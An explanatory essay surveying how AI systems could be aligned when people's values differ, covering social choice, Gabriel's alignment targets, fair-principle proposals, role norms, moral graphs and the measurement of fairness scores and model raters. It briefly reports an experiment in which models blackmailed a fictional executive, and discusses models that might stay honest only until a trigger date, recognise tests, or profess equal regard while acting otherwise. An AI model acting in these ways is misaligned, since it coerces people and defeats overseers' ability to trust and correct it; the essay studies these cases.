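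Arrow also took the options as given. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an observation by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous variety of responses. A model can therefore sometimes produce a new response that more people accept, as the approval for two-paragraph political answers shows. This doesn't help when the options are fixed, as when a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it.

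The independence condition matters more in practice than the circles do. A reward model that ranks by Borda count can reverse its ranking of two responses because of the other responses in the pool, which developers choose, as happened with the five voters because of C. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, and its ranking is sensitive to which models are compared. Tactical voting is less of a worry with paid raters, who have little to gain from it, than with users who want to change how a public chatbot behaves.

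Losses in average utility can occur without circles or an unusual pool, though they may usually be small. In the coffee experiment, a distortion of 1.28 meant that even the worst-served group got 78% of what the best single mix of coffees could have given it. But few people have much at stake in a choice of coffee, and the loss is likely to be larger when a minority cares far more than the majority does, as with the Pell Grants. A developer can look for such cases by asking raters how much a response matters to them as well as which one they prefer. She then has to decide whether one rater's "matters a great deal" means the same as another's, and raters who know how she will use the answers have a reason to exaggerate.

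## What should an AI system be aligned with when people's values differ?

Before designers can combine people's views, they have to decide which facts about people a system should respond to. They could use what people say, what they do, what they would want if they knew more, or what is good for them. This choice can greatly change how the system behaves, even when it serves only one person.

### Six possible targets

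*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system could be aligned with. The table applies them to an invented case. A landlord tells an AI agent to fill an empty flat as fast as possible. He has always turned away applicants with foreign names.

| Target | What the agent does | Gabriel's worry about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Lets the flat to the first person who replies, at any rent | People rarely spell out everything they mean |
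| Expressed intentions | Quickly finds a reliable tenant at a normal rent | An intention can be misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Turns away applicants with foreign names, as he does | Choices can reflect prejudice, addiction or low expectations |
| Informed preferences | Stops doing so if his only reason was a false belief that they pay late | A well-informed person may still want to harm others |
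| Interests | Charges a desperate family as much as it can pay | What benefits one person may wrong another |
| Values | Treats applicants fairly, by his own or his society's standard | People disagree about the standard |

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, takes his objection to informed preferences from David Hume, who thought that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal. If the landlord simply dislikes foreigners, learning that they pay on time won't change his mind. Other philosophers reply that being rational includes having worthwhile goals, so someone who gives up friends and health to count blades of grass is irrational however well informed he is. But they disagree about which goals are worthwhile, so their view gives a designer little guidance.

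People agree more about interests than about values, since almost everyone counts health, shelter, education and friendship as good for a person. Gabriel therefore treats human interests as a rough limit on what AI may do. Aligning AI with interests alone is not enough, because stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong.

Gabriel favours values partly because an agent aligned with them can still take each of the other targets into account. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, the agent would follow the landlord's wishes unless they harmed someone else. Values can also cover animals, future people and the natural world. Gabriel notes that in practice a system can be aligned only with people's beliefs about value, whether or not there are moral facts behind those beliefs.

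Some engineers hope to solve the technical problem first and choose the values later. Gabriel doubts that the two tasks are that separate. Reinforcement learning maximises a total reward, which suits moral theories such as utilitarianism that also maximise a total. It suits theories of rights less well, because a right forbids some actions whatever the benefits. This obstacle looks smaller than it did in 2020, because developers have since trained models on written rules, including some absolute ones. But training still doesn't guarantee that a model will treat those rules as absolute.

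### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel argues that when people disagree about values, designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. He thinks that trying to build the true moral theory into the system would fail even if somebody found the theory. Following John Rawls, he holds that reasonable people would still disagree, because evidence and argument alone would not convince them all. Building the theory into a powerful technology would then impose it on everyone who rejected it. Gabriel suggests three ways to find fair principles instead.

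One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are his main example, since African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions all contain arguments for them. Rights against violence have the widest support but give a system little guidance on what to aim for, whereas less widely supported rights, such as those to health care or education, give more. Codes of AI ethics agree less than they seem to. A 2019 review of 84 of them found five recurring principles, including fairness and transparency, but their interpretation varied between codes, and few of the codes came from Africa or South America.

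Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the landlord or the applicant with a foreign name would be unlikely to let the agent judge applicants by their names. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the world's worst-off people. His third suggestion is democratic discussion and voting, which adds legitimacy because people have actually endorsed the result, not just hypothetically.

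Robinson points out in *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* that preferring fairness to truth is itself a moral choice. She contrasts political solutions, such as Gabriel's, with epistemic ones, which treat people's disagreement as evidence about what is right. Suppose factory farming is a grave wrong that most people accept. A fair vote would probably keep it, while a system that weighed the moral arguments might not. But that system could also reach a terrible conclusion and act on it against everyone's wishes. Robinson argues that both designs carry moral risk, so choosing one means judging which risk is worse. Gabriel partly anticipates this. He wants any process to allow for widespread moral error, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. That is a reason to keep the principles open to revision, though a fair process could still make them worse.

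In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) raises a different problem, which is that general principles rarely settle particular cases. "Treat applicants fairly" leaves open whether the agent may prefer people with steady jobs. Razeghi cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models. How a model resolves such cases becomes visible only in its responses once people are using it, so an audit of a fixed set of texts can miss it. People who agree on principles therefore also need to agree on who interprets them, as countries do when they set up courts. Razeghi's argument leaves room for written principles but shows that they don't determine what a system will do on their own.

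### Claims on a system

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop the appeal to fairness in *A Matter of Principle*. They argue that aligning AI with intentions, or with the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties and fails to take seriously the need to justify the system to all of them. A rejected applicant can reasonably ask why the agent turned her away, and "the landlord wanted it" does not justify the decision to her. Gabriel and Keeling conclude that AI should be aligned with whatever principles come out of a fair process.

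No current training method looks much like such a process. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives good enough grounds for thinking an answer is correct or makes it politically legitimate. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) doubts that real institutions could ever be fully fair, because some participants always have more power, expertise and information. A defender of such processes can answer that fairness comes in degrees. A process that includes both tenants and landlords is fairer than one that includes only landlords, even if the landlords have better lawyers.

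A fair process also has to deal with claims of different strengths. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength to defend adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. Suppose two kinds of applicant have claims to a flat with strengths of 55 and 45. If every landlord in a city uses the same ranking, the stronger kind gets all of the first 100 flats. A lottery weighted by strength would give the weaker kind about 45 of them. But the lottery often passes over the stronger claim, which is easier to accept when the claims are nearly equal than when one family is homeless and the other wants a larger kitchen.

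### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version of informed preferences, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. An advanced AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to "the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that people would share under those conditions. The proposal is attractive because it would correct mistakes without locking in today's opinions. Patients in 1800 asked doctors to bleed them because they wanted to recover. An AI that extrapolated their wishes would have looked for a treatment that worked.

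But extrapolated people may still disagree. Suppose two people oppose assisted dying. One fears that doctors will pressure disabled patients, and good evidence from countries that allow it could change her mind. The other believes that life is sacred, and no medical evidence bears on that. If Hume was right, knowing more and thinking faster would settle the first objection but could leave the second unchanged.

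The result also depends on how the designers define the extrapolation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that every attempt to correct preferences relies on judgements that the preferences themselves don't supply, such as what counts as full information or which conditions, like addiction, disqualify a choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that people's values also change for reasons other than correcting a mistake, such as drift, deliberate effort or a new way of life. A man who becomes a monk may come to care about different things without having been mistaken before. Designers extrapolating his wishes have to decide whether to include that change.

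Yudkowsky expected some disagreement, so he wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and to need less agreement to block an action than to take one. Nearly everyone might agree to preventing a deadly pandemic, and that alone would be very valuable. But holding back doesn't help when a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, because doing nothing wastes the kidney. Designers would also have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, which is Seth Baum's question of standing.

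Extrapolating people's values is also dangerous in practice, because nobody can check a prediction of what people would conclude after far more thought than anyone has given the matter. A system that acted on such a prediction could override what people actually say. Extrapolation is safest when people have made a clear factual mistake, because the system can tell them what they missed and let them decide.

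### Norms that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem starts with treating preferences as basic. In the usual approach, which they call "preferentist", people act to satisfy their preferences, rationality means maximising expected utility, and an aligned system satisfies one person's preferences or some combination of many people's. They object partly for reasons discussed earlier, such as incommensurable values and preferences that people construct when asked. They add that the standard mathematics can't easily express some ordinary values.

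A standard reward function depends only on the current situation and action, so it can miss obligations created in the past, such as promises. If a robot has promised to return a book by Friday, the book on its shelf that day looks the same as if it had made no promise. The reward function can't penalise breaking the promise unless the designers have included promises in the description of the situation. A utility function that scores whole histories can represent the promise, but it makes values even harder to infer from behaviour, because whatever a person does will fit a function that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else.

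Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for some uses. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against price or time against comfort, and a single score does little harm if the system's reach is limited. Problems arise when designers apply such scores more broadly. A rating of how well a response follows instructions, for example, doesn't measure what would be good for the user over ten years.

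For broader systems, they propose norms that suit the system's role and are agreed on by the people it affects. A tax adviser, for example, should look for every legal deduction but not invent receipts, even if the client would like her to. She can do the job well without sharing the client's religion or politics. A general-purpose assistant would likewise follow the ideal of a good assistant. Different systems would follow different norms, so nobody would have to find one set of values for all of them.

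The norms of a role can be bad, though. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey published in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. A medical AI that followed the professional norm in 1961 would have hidden the diagnosis from patients who might have wanted to put their affairs in order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that a norm has authority only if everyone affected would agree to it, and patients might well have objected. That answer is convincing, but it makes their proposal depend on a fair procedure as much as Gabriel's does.

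Aligning an AI system with standards for its particular role narrows what people have to agree on. People who disagree about the good life may still agree about what tax software should be allowed to do. This advantage shrinks as the role broadens, and it is smallest for an assistant that people consult about taxes, medicine, marriage and politics.

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, also thinks that AI should follow shared norms instead of preferences extracted from individuals. She stresses that these norms change, so static documents such as constitutions are not enough. The cancer surveys partly support her, since a system with its rules fixed in 1961 would have been badly out of date by 1979. But one that tracked the norms perfectly would still have deceived patients until doctors changed their minds.

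### Values cards and the moral graph

Other researchers keep values as the target but want much richer descriptions of them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that existing projects collect a jumble of comments. The "values" that won broad support in the public constitution project with Anthropic included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", neither of which helps a model decide how to answer a difficult question.

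Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake. A chatbot interviews each participant about a specific request to an AI model and helps turn the answers into a "values card", which describes what the person thinks a good response should pay attention to.

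One of the requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. People asked for rules might offer contradictory ones, such as "pro-choice" and "follow the word of the religious leader". The criteria people gave in interviews conflicted less. Some wanted the model to help the girl make her own choice without pushing an agenda, and others wanted it to help her find more experienced people in her life, so one response could do both.

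Participants then say which of two cards is wiser for a given situation. Their answers form a "moral graph", with arrows from each card to those judged wiser. The result can differ from that of a vote. Suppose 100 people consider how a model should advise a parent whose children misbehave. Sixty value firm rules, thirty value finding out what is upsetting the children, and ten value repairing the relationship after a quarrel. A vote would choose firm rules. But if most participants judge the second value wiser than the first and the third wiser than the second, the third ranks highest, although only ten people proposed it.

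Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests. Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had named these women as experts.

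These results are encouraging for such divisive topics, but they measure how people felt about the process. The researchers left training a model on the graph for later work, so participants were not judging how a model would behave. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. As in the kidney interviews, they may have been forming views and not just discovering them, and a language model's elegant wording could influence which cards sound wise. Settling disagreements about which card is wiser still requires a voting rule, and the arrows could even form a cycle, as majority preferences can.

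The method is also better suited to advice than to conflicts of interest. Advice to the girl can respect both her independence and her elders' experience, but a law must either permit an abortion or forbid it. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their approach is not the best one when one side has to lose.

### Aligning institutions as well

Edelman and colleagues extend the idea beyond AI models. They argue that aligning a system with its operator's intentions achieves little if the operator's goals have drifted from what people value. For example, someone joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The recommendation algorithm records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each step loses some of what she wanted, and pressure for revenue then passes back down to the algorithm.

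Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that record why people care about something and how their values fit together. A preference ranking treats an addict's choice and a considered one alike. Plain text, as in a written constitution, leaves room for slogans and can be applied clumsily, as when an automatic moderator bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. A thick model would record that a user values health because it lets her play with her children, so an assistant would not put her on a joyless diet to add a few months to her life. They compare such models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say.

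Comparing these models to a grammar makes the proposal sound more neutral than it is, because the models are supposed to separate legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from passing fads and addictions. Someone who has followed a football team for forty years might dispute how a model classifies that loyalty. Edelman and colleagues can reply that designers already make such distinctions whenever they choose which preferences to ask about, and that explicit distinctions are easier to challenge than hidden ones. That is a good reason to try the approach, but so far there is little to test, since they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

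### Whether a fixed specification must fail

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed target will keep a highly capable, autonomous system aligned, whether the target is a reward function, a constitution or a learned model of preferences. The argument combines three problems. Because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", records of what people choose can't establish what a system should do. According to Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, some values have no common measure, so no single ranking can adequately represent them all. And capable systems change the world in ways that make their instructions outdated.

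Spizzirri illustrates the last problem with consent. Developers train an assistant to get a user's approval before doing anything important. Over months the user grows attached to the assistant and approves things she would never have accepted from a stranger. The assistant has followed its rule, but the developers had not imagined approval that comes from a relationship with a machine.

Spizzirri claims that the usual remedies undermine one another. Collecting more data on people's choices also brings in their unresolvable conflicts. Keeping several objectives separate avoids forcing those conflicts into one score, but the meanings of those objectives change as the system changes the world. New data can't fully correct for that change if people and systems still describe the new situation in old terms.

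Spizzirri objects only to specifications that stop responding to the life they govern, not to specification itself, and accepts that fixed rules are often adequate for limited tools under supervision. Monthly retraining doesn't solve the problem, because the system pursues a fixed target between updates. An "open" system would keep revising both its goals and its understanding of concepts such as consent through continual dealings with people.

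Even the narrower conclusion doesn't follow from all three problems. Spizzirri admits that openness doesn't close Hume's gap and that an open system must still choose when values conflict, so those two problems count no more against fixed specifications than against open ones. Incommensurability also doesn't show that every fixed target misrepresents people. A set of utility functions can leave hard choices open, and if neither option is better, a system that picks one hasn't obviously made a mistake.

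Changing circumstances are a problem for fixed rules, but some fixed wording adapts better than other wording. The United States Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, while courts have changed their view of which punishments those are. Spizzirri's example would be handled better by a rule requiring the assistant to seek consent that the user would still endorse if she saw how it had won her trust than by "get approval". Spizzirri objects to a similar proposal, to fix a procedure instead of its results, on the grounds that the procedure could become outdated too. That possibility is a reason to allow amendments, which a constitution can do.

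Open systems can also go wrong, as Tay did because it kept learning from its users. Spizzirri accepts that an open system's values might drift or be manipulated, and that checking them would be at least as hard as checking a fixed target. The hope is that people could watch such a system develop and step in, as they do with children. But children grow up slowly, one at a time, among people very like themselves, and an AI system might develop under none of these conditions.

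The evidence so far isn't enough to choose between the two designs. Spizzirri cites the experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional executive as a sign that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. That is right, but nobody ran the same test on an open system, so the experiment can't show that fixed targets caused the blackmail.

### Whether anyone could know that a system is aligned

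In a 2024 article in *AI & Society*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argued that reliably aligning a large language model with human values is impossible, whatever those values are. His reasoning resembles Wittgenstein's argument about the pupil told to keep adding 2. Any amount of good behaviour is equally consistent with a model having learned to be honest and with it having learned to be honest only until a certain date, or until it controls a power station. Because there are infinitely many such alternatives, Arvan concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

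That last step doesn't follow, because an infinite number of possibilities can have a small total probability. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that a model is honest for good. She divides the other 50% among "honest until day 1" (25%), "honest until day 2" (12.5%) and so on, halving the probability each time. If the model is still honest after day 10, the only alternatives left are ones to which she initially gave a total of about 0.05%, so her confidence that it is honest for good rises to about 99.9%.

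Arvan could fairly ask what justifies her starting point. People trust one another partly because they share a biology and a long history, and they have less basis for trusting a new kind of machine. Some of the alternatives are also less far-fetched when a model can tell that people are testing it. The argument is therefore a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that alignment is impossible. Because it concerns what observers can know about a system, it applies as much to a system that keeps revising its values as to one with a fixed target.

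### Aligned for whom

LaCroix thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a system is aligned without qualification. He borrows the "principal-agent problem" from economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). For instance, a shareholder who relies on a manager may suffer if the manager has different goals or knows things the shareholder doesn't. LaCroix argues that things can go wrong with AI because the system has the wrong objective, because people can't see what it is doing, or because the people it affects want different things.

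Predictive policing shows all three. A police force wants to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the system predicts it from past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have been. The system sends more officers to districts that already had many, they make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. The system may serve the police department's goals fairly well while failing residents, who usually can't inspect or correct it.

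On this view, a system can be aligned for one group and misaligned for another. The useful question is whether it is aligned enough, for whom and with what drawbacks. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in a paper summarised by Legal Theory Blog, similarly add a category of "debatable alignment" between alignment and misalignment. They argue that the risk of misalignment depends on how autonomous a system is, how complex its task is and how much people's values differ about it.

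LaCroix's argument allows for specification, even a fixed one. He accepts that something close to full alignment is possible for systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because its goal is precise and few people's interests conflict over it. He hypothesizes that alignment becomes harder as systems do more things, in more places, for more kinds of people. For a general-purpose system, he thinks the values that everyone shares are too few or too vague to serve as a target. One reason to agree is that if 99.9% of the world's people accepted a principle, about 8 million would still reject it. But Gabriel's proposal requires only principles that people widely regard as fair, not unanimity about values.

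LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, to be managed through regulators, audits, public consultation and ways for people to contest decisions. But a regulator who hears from both the landlord and the applicant he turned away still needs a moral standard for deciding between them, and Gabriel's fair principles are one candidate. LaCroix's account also addresses a problem that a theory of fairness can easily miss, which is that even an excellent agreement about how the landlord's agent should treat applicants won't protect them if they can't find out how it ranked them.

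## How can a measure of values be tested?

A rejected applicant could challenge a landlord's AI agent more easily if someone had measured how fairly the agent treats people. But nobody can observe fairness directly, so a measure of fairness needs evidence that it works. Psychologists and political scientists have long had this problem with intelligence, ideology and other "constructs", their word for things that people can only infer. They test whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and whether it has construct validity, meaning that it captures the intended concept. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapted these tests to computer systems.

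### Defining the concept first

Suppose a company has a chatbot that advises landlords. Staff collect 500 of its answers about choosing tenants, ask raters to score each for fairness from 0 to 10, and report an average of 7.8.

They have skipped the housing office's first step, which was to define fairness. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should write down an explicit definition of a concept before they design any procedure to measure it. Without one, each rater uses her own definition. Wallach and colleagues give the example of two popular tests for stereotyping in language models, in which crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

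A written definition also lets people without technical training object to it. In Wallach and colleagues' main example, developers measure demeaning text by counting patterns such as comparisons of people to animals. Disabled people might point out that the list of patterns omits calling them "inspirational". They could hardly raise this objection if the definition existed only as software.

Suppose the company now defines a fair answer as one that demeans no group and gives the same advice about applicants with the same income and references, regardless of name or sex. It can then test whether its score measures fairness in this sense.

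### Testing the score

The simplest test of reliability is to have the raters score the same answers again a few weeks later. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose "effectiveness" score, calculated from pupils' test results, went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The company should also try different wordings, such as asking how unfair an answer is. Some variation will come from the raters, because people's moral judgements waver, as the repeated kidney decisions showed.

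Hiring more raters reduces random variation but not a shared bias. A simple model of one rating is

rating = fairness + shared bias + random error

If the random errors in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the average of 100 independent ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.2 (2/√100). But if every rater gives polite answers an extra point, the average for a polite answer stays one point too high however many raters there are. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains that these two faults need different repairs. An unreliable measure may rest on a sound idea and need only better execution, while an invalid one may measure something else well.

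Next, the company should check that the score covers everything in the definition and combines the parts sensibly. Suppose 490 of the answers score 8 and the other ten, which insult immigrants, score 0. The average is still 7.8. Under the definition, a fair answer demeans nobody, so the company should report the number of insulting answers separately.

Comparing the score with another measure can reveal unfairness that raters can't see. A rater who reads one answer at a time doesn't know whether the advice would differ for an applicant with another name. The company could send each question twice, changing only the name, and count how often the advice changes. If it changes in 20% of pairs, the 7.8 is misleading. The score also shouldn't closely track measures of other things. If it rises and falls almost exactly with politeness, the raters are probably scoring politeness.

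A measure's agreement with another measure is reassuring only if the other one is sound. Jacobs and Wallach note that two programs for predicting whether defendants will reoffend may agree because both count arrests, and so miss crimes that lead to no arrest.

A good score should also predict what happens outside the test, such as whether landlords who follow the advice accept equally qualified applicants at similar rates. This kind of check exposed a serious fault in American programmes that offer extra help to the patients with the greatest medical needs. A model selected patients by predicting the cost of their care, and only 18% of those it picked were Black. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs, because less is spent on people who have less access to care, even when their needs are the same.

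Jacobs and Wallach also count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. Even if a thermometer's accuracy doesn't depend on how people use the reading, a fairness score can change what it measures once the company trains the chatbot to raise it. Wallach and colleagues also warn that a filter for demeaning text might block people from a targeted group who want help writing about their own experiences.

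### Comparing scores between countries

Suppose raters in two countries score the same answers, and the averages are 7 and 6. Raters in the first country may find the answers fairer, or they may just give higher numbers. Statisticians separate these possibilities by modelling each rating as

rating = a + b × perceived fairness + error

If raters in both countries perceive a fairness of 5 and b is 1 in both, an a of 2 in one country and 1 in the other would produce these averages. When only b is the same, researchers can still study how fairness relates to other things within each country. To compare averages between countries, a must also be the same, a condition called scalar invariance.

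The European Social Survey's widely used 21-question version of the questionnaire for Schwartz's ten values failed this test. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that Eldad Davidov and colleagues could separate only seven values in the data, after merging some neighbouring ones. For those seven, b matched across countries but a did not, so a ranking of countries by their average score on one of these values may partly reflect how people in each country answer questions.

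Geert Hofstede, whose survey of cultural differences is also popular, tried to avoid the problem by comparing IBM employees in different countries. As *Clusters of cultures* explains, he reasoned that people with similar jobs and training would differ only in culture. Matching people rules out some other explanations for differences in their answers, but they may still understand the questions differently.

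Some researchers think the problem is exaggerated. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that failed tests can result from using scales with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in a country answers 6 or 7 out of 7, the answers have little room to vary, so related questions can look unrelated even when people understand them well. Welzel and colleagues would rather check whether the scores relate to other things as theory predicts. In reply, *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) points out that statistical methods for such scales exist, and that checking scores against other things across countries already assumes the scores are comparable. A failed test is therefore a warning, but not proof, that people understood the questions differently. Interviewing some of them about what they thought the questions meant would help settle this.

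### Scores that change with the format

Researchers also give these surveys to language models to find out whose values the models reflect. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind the resulting scores: that a model's answers stay stable when the format changes, that its alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts its alignment on others, and that a prompt can make it answer as people from a given country would. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

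One test of stability used 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the options could therefore affect which country a model seemed to resemble.

They then tested preferences that models show indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The table shows how many dimensions had a statistically significant shift when the procedure changed.

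| Change in procedure | Dimensions that shifted, out of six |
|---|---|
| Rating letters separately instead of comparing them | 3 |
| Using a scale with four, five or six points | 5 |
| Answering as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 3 |

Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A career coach might look for different qualities from a hiring manager, and having to give reasons might improve a judgement. But there is no similar reason for a judgement to change with the order of the options.

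To test the second assumption, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries using all six dimensions. When they used only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the originals little better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers, so this is a limit of the survey rather than of the models. It still gives the company a reason not to assume that a chatbot that treats women fairly also treats older applicants fairly.

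The models were also poor at imitating particular countries. With a standard prompt, their answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from one another. A prompt optimised on examples reduced the ratio to 1.9, so much of the failure came from the prompt. Some of the remaining gap may arise because a country's average can fall between two options, while a model has to pick one.

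Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model did show such preferences. When the researchers added a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison among 11 countries. People's answers about driverless cars changed in a similar way once they could choose equal treatment. However, GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives count equally while acting otherwise. A researcher could investigate this by giving it decisions, such as how to divide an aid budget, and varying only the country.

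Newer models may answer more consistently, but researchers have to vary the format again to find out. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans before running a test, which makes it harder to pick the format that gives the most striking result.

### Language models as raters

The company might replace its raters with a language model, which is faster and cheaper. Developers usually justify this by showing that the model agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judged whether chatbots' responses broke particular rules. It agreed with individual human raters 86.7% of the time, while they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports a model that seemed to do better than people. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the model scored 0.724 with the human majority,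 while the five human raters scored 0.560 with one another.

That second comparison favours the model because a majority verdict is more reliable than one person's. Suppose three people and a model each give the right verdict 80% of the time, independently, on yes-or-no questions. Any two of the people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time, so the model agrees with it about 74% of the time. The model therefore looks better than the people, although it is equally accurate. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), replacing individual raters with their majority raised agreement with models by 0.08 on average.

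He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made the comparison fairer by comparing each human rater with the pooled verdict of the others. They used three sets of ratings of software, such as how well a message explained a change to a program. The best models from the original studies all fell below this human standard overall, and newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. On some disputed items a model seemed to beat people, but in one such case a person put in the model's place showed the same advantage. Choosing items because certain raters disagreed makes those raters look inconsistent, so an outsider looks better by comparison. The same statistical problem applies to ratings of values, although these ratings concerned software.

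Even a fair comparison with the average can hide a minority's view. Suppose two of the company's ten raters belong to a group that landlords often turn away. All ten agree on 80 of 100 answers. On the other 20, those two call the answer unfair and the other eight call it fair. A model that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with the raters 96% of the time on average, but it disagrees with those two on all 20 disputed answers, though they are the people most likely to be harmed by the advice.

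Raters from outside a group can underestimate or overestimate harm to it. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. A majority of outsiders might therefore let through some insults and remove other posts that the group finds harmless. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on human ratings, describes a method in which developers must openly choose the make-up of a "jury" and can see how its verdict changes when they alter it.

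However, models' labels don't necessarily match the majority group's more closely. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' labels with those of individual raters on four sets of texts. The models' labels were closer to white raters' in some sets and to non-white raters' in another, and the differences were small. This is good evidence against a consistent bias toward either group, although the category "non-white" combines groups whose views may differ in opposite directions. The amount of disagreement among raters about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than the raters' demographics did. This is partly unavoidable, since a single label can't match raters who disagree with each other.

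A model could instead estimate how people's verdicts would divide. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on judgements of hate speech, emotion and chatbot helpfulness. They compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which developers had trained on problems with a single checkable answer. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models came closer to the true division in only 18% of comparisons. Ordinary models usually did better when prompted to think step by step, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Training on problems with one right answer may lead a model to treat every question as if it had one.

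Rating forms can also hide disagreement, because a rater who thinks both "fair" and "unfair" are defensible has to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, and the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by theirs.

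### When people disagree about the concept

The company can test its score against its own definition of fairness, but some tenants may reject that definition. They might think a fair adviser should help people whom landlords have long turned away, even if those people have weaker references. No set of rated answers can settle which definition is right, because the raters had to use one definition or another.

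LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, conclude that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark scores a system's answers to a set of test cases by comparing them with correct answers. They point out that philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no agreed answer. The Moral Machine's data can't supply correct answers, because they record what visitors chose rather than what a car ought to do. Philosophers also dispute whether there are any moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if there are, a system will meet rare situations that no test included.

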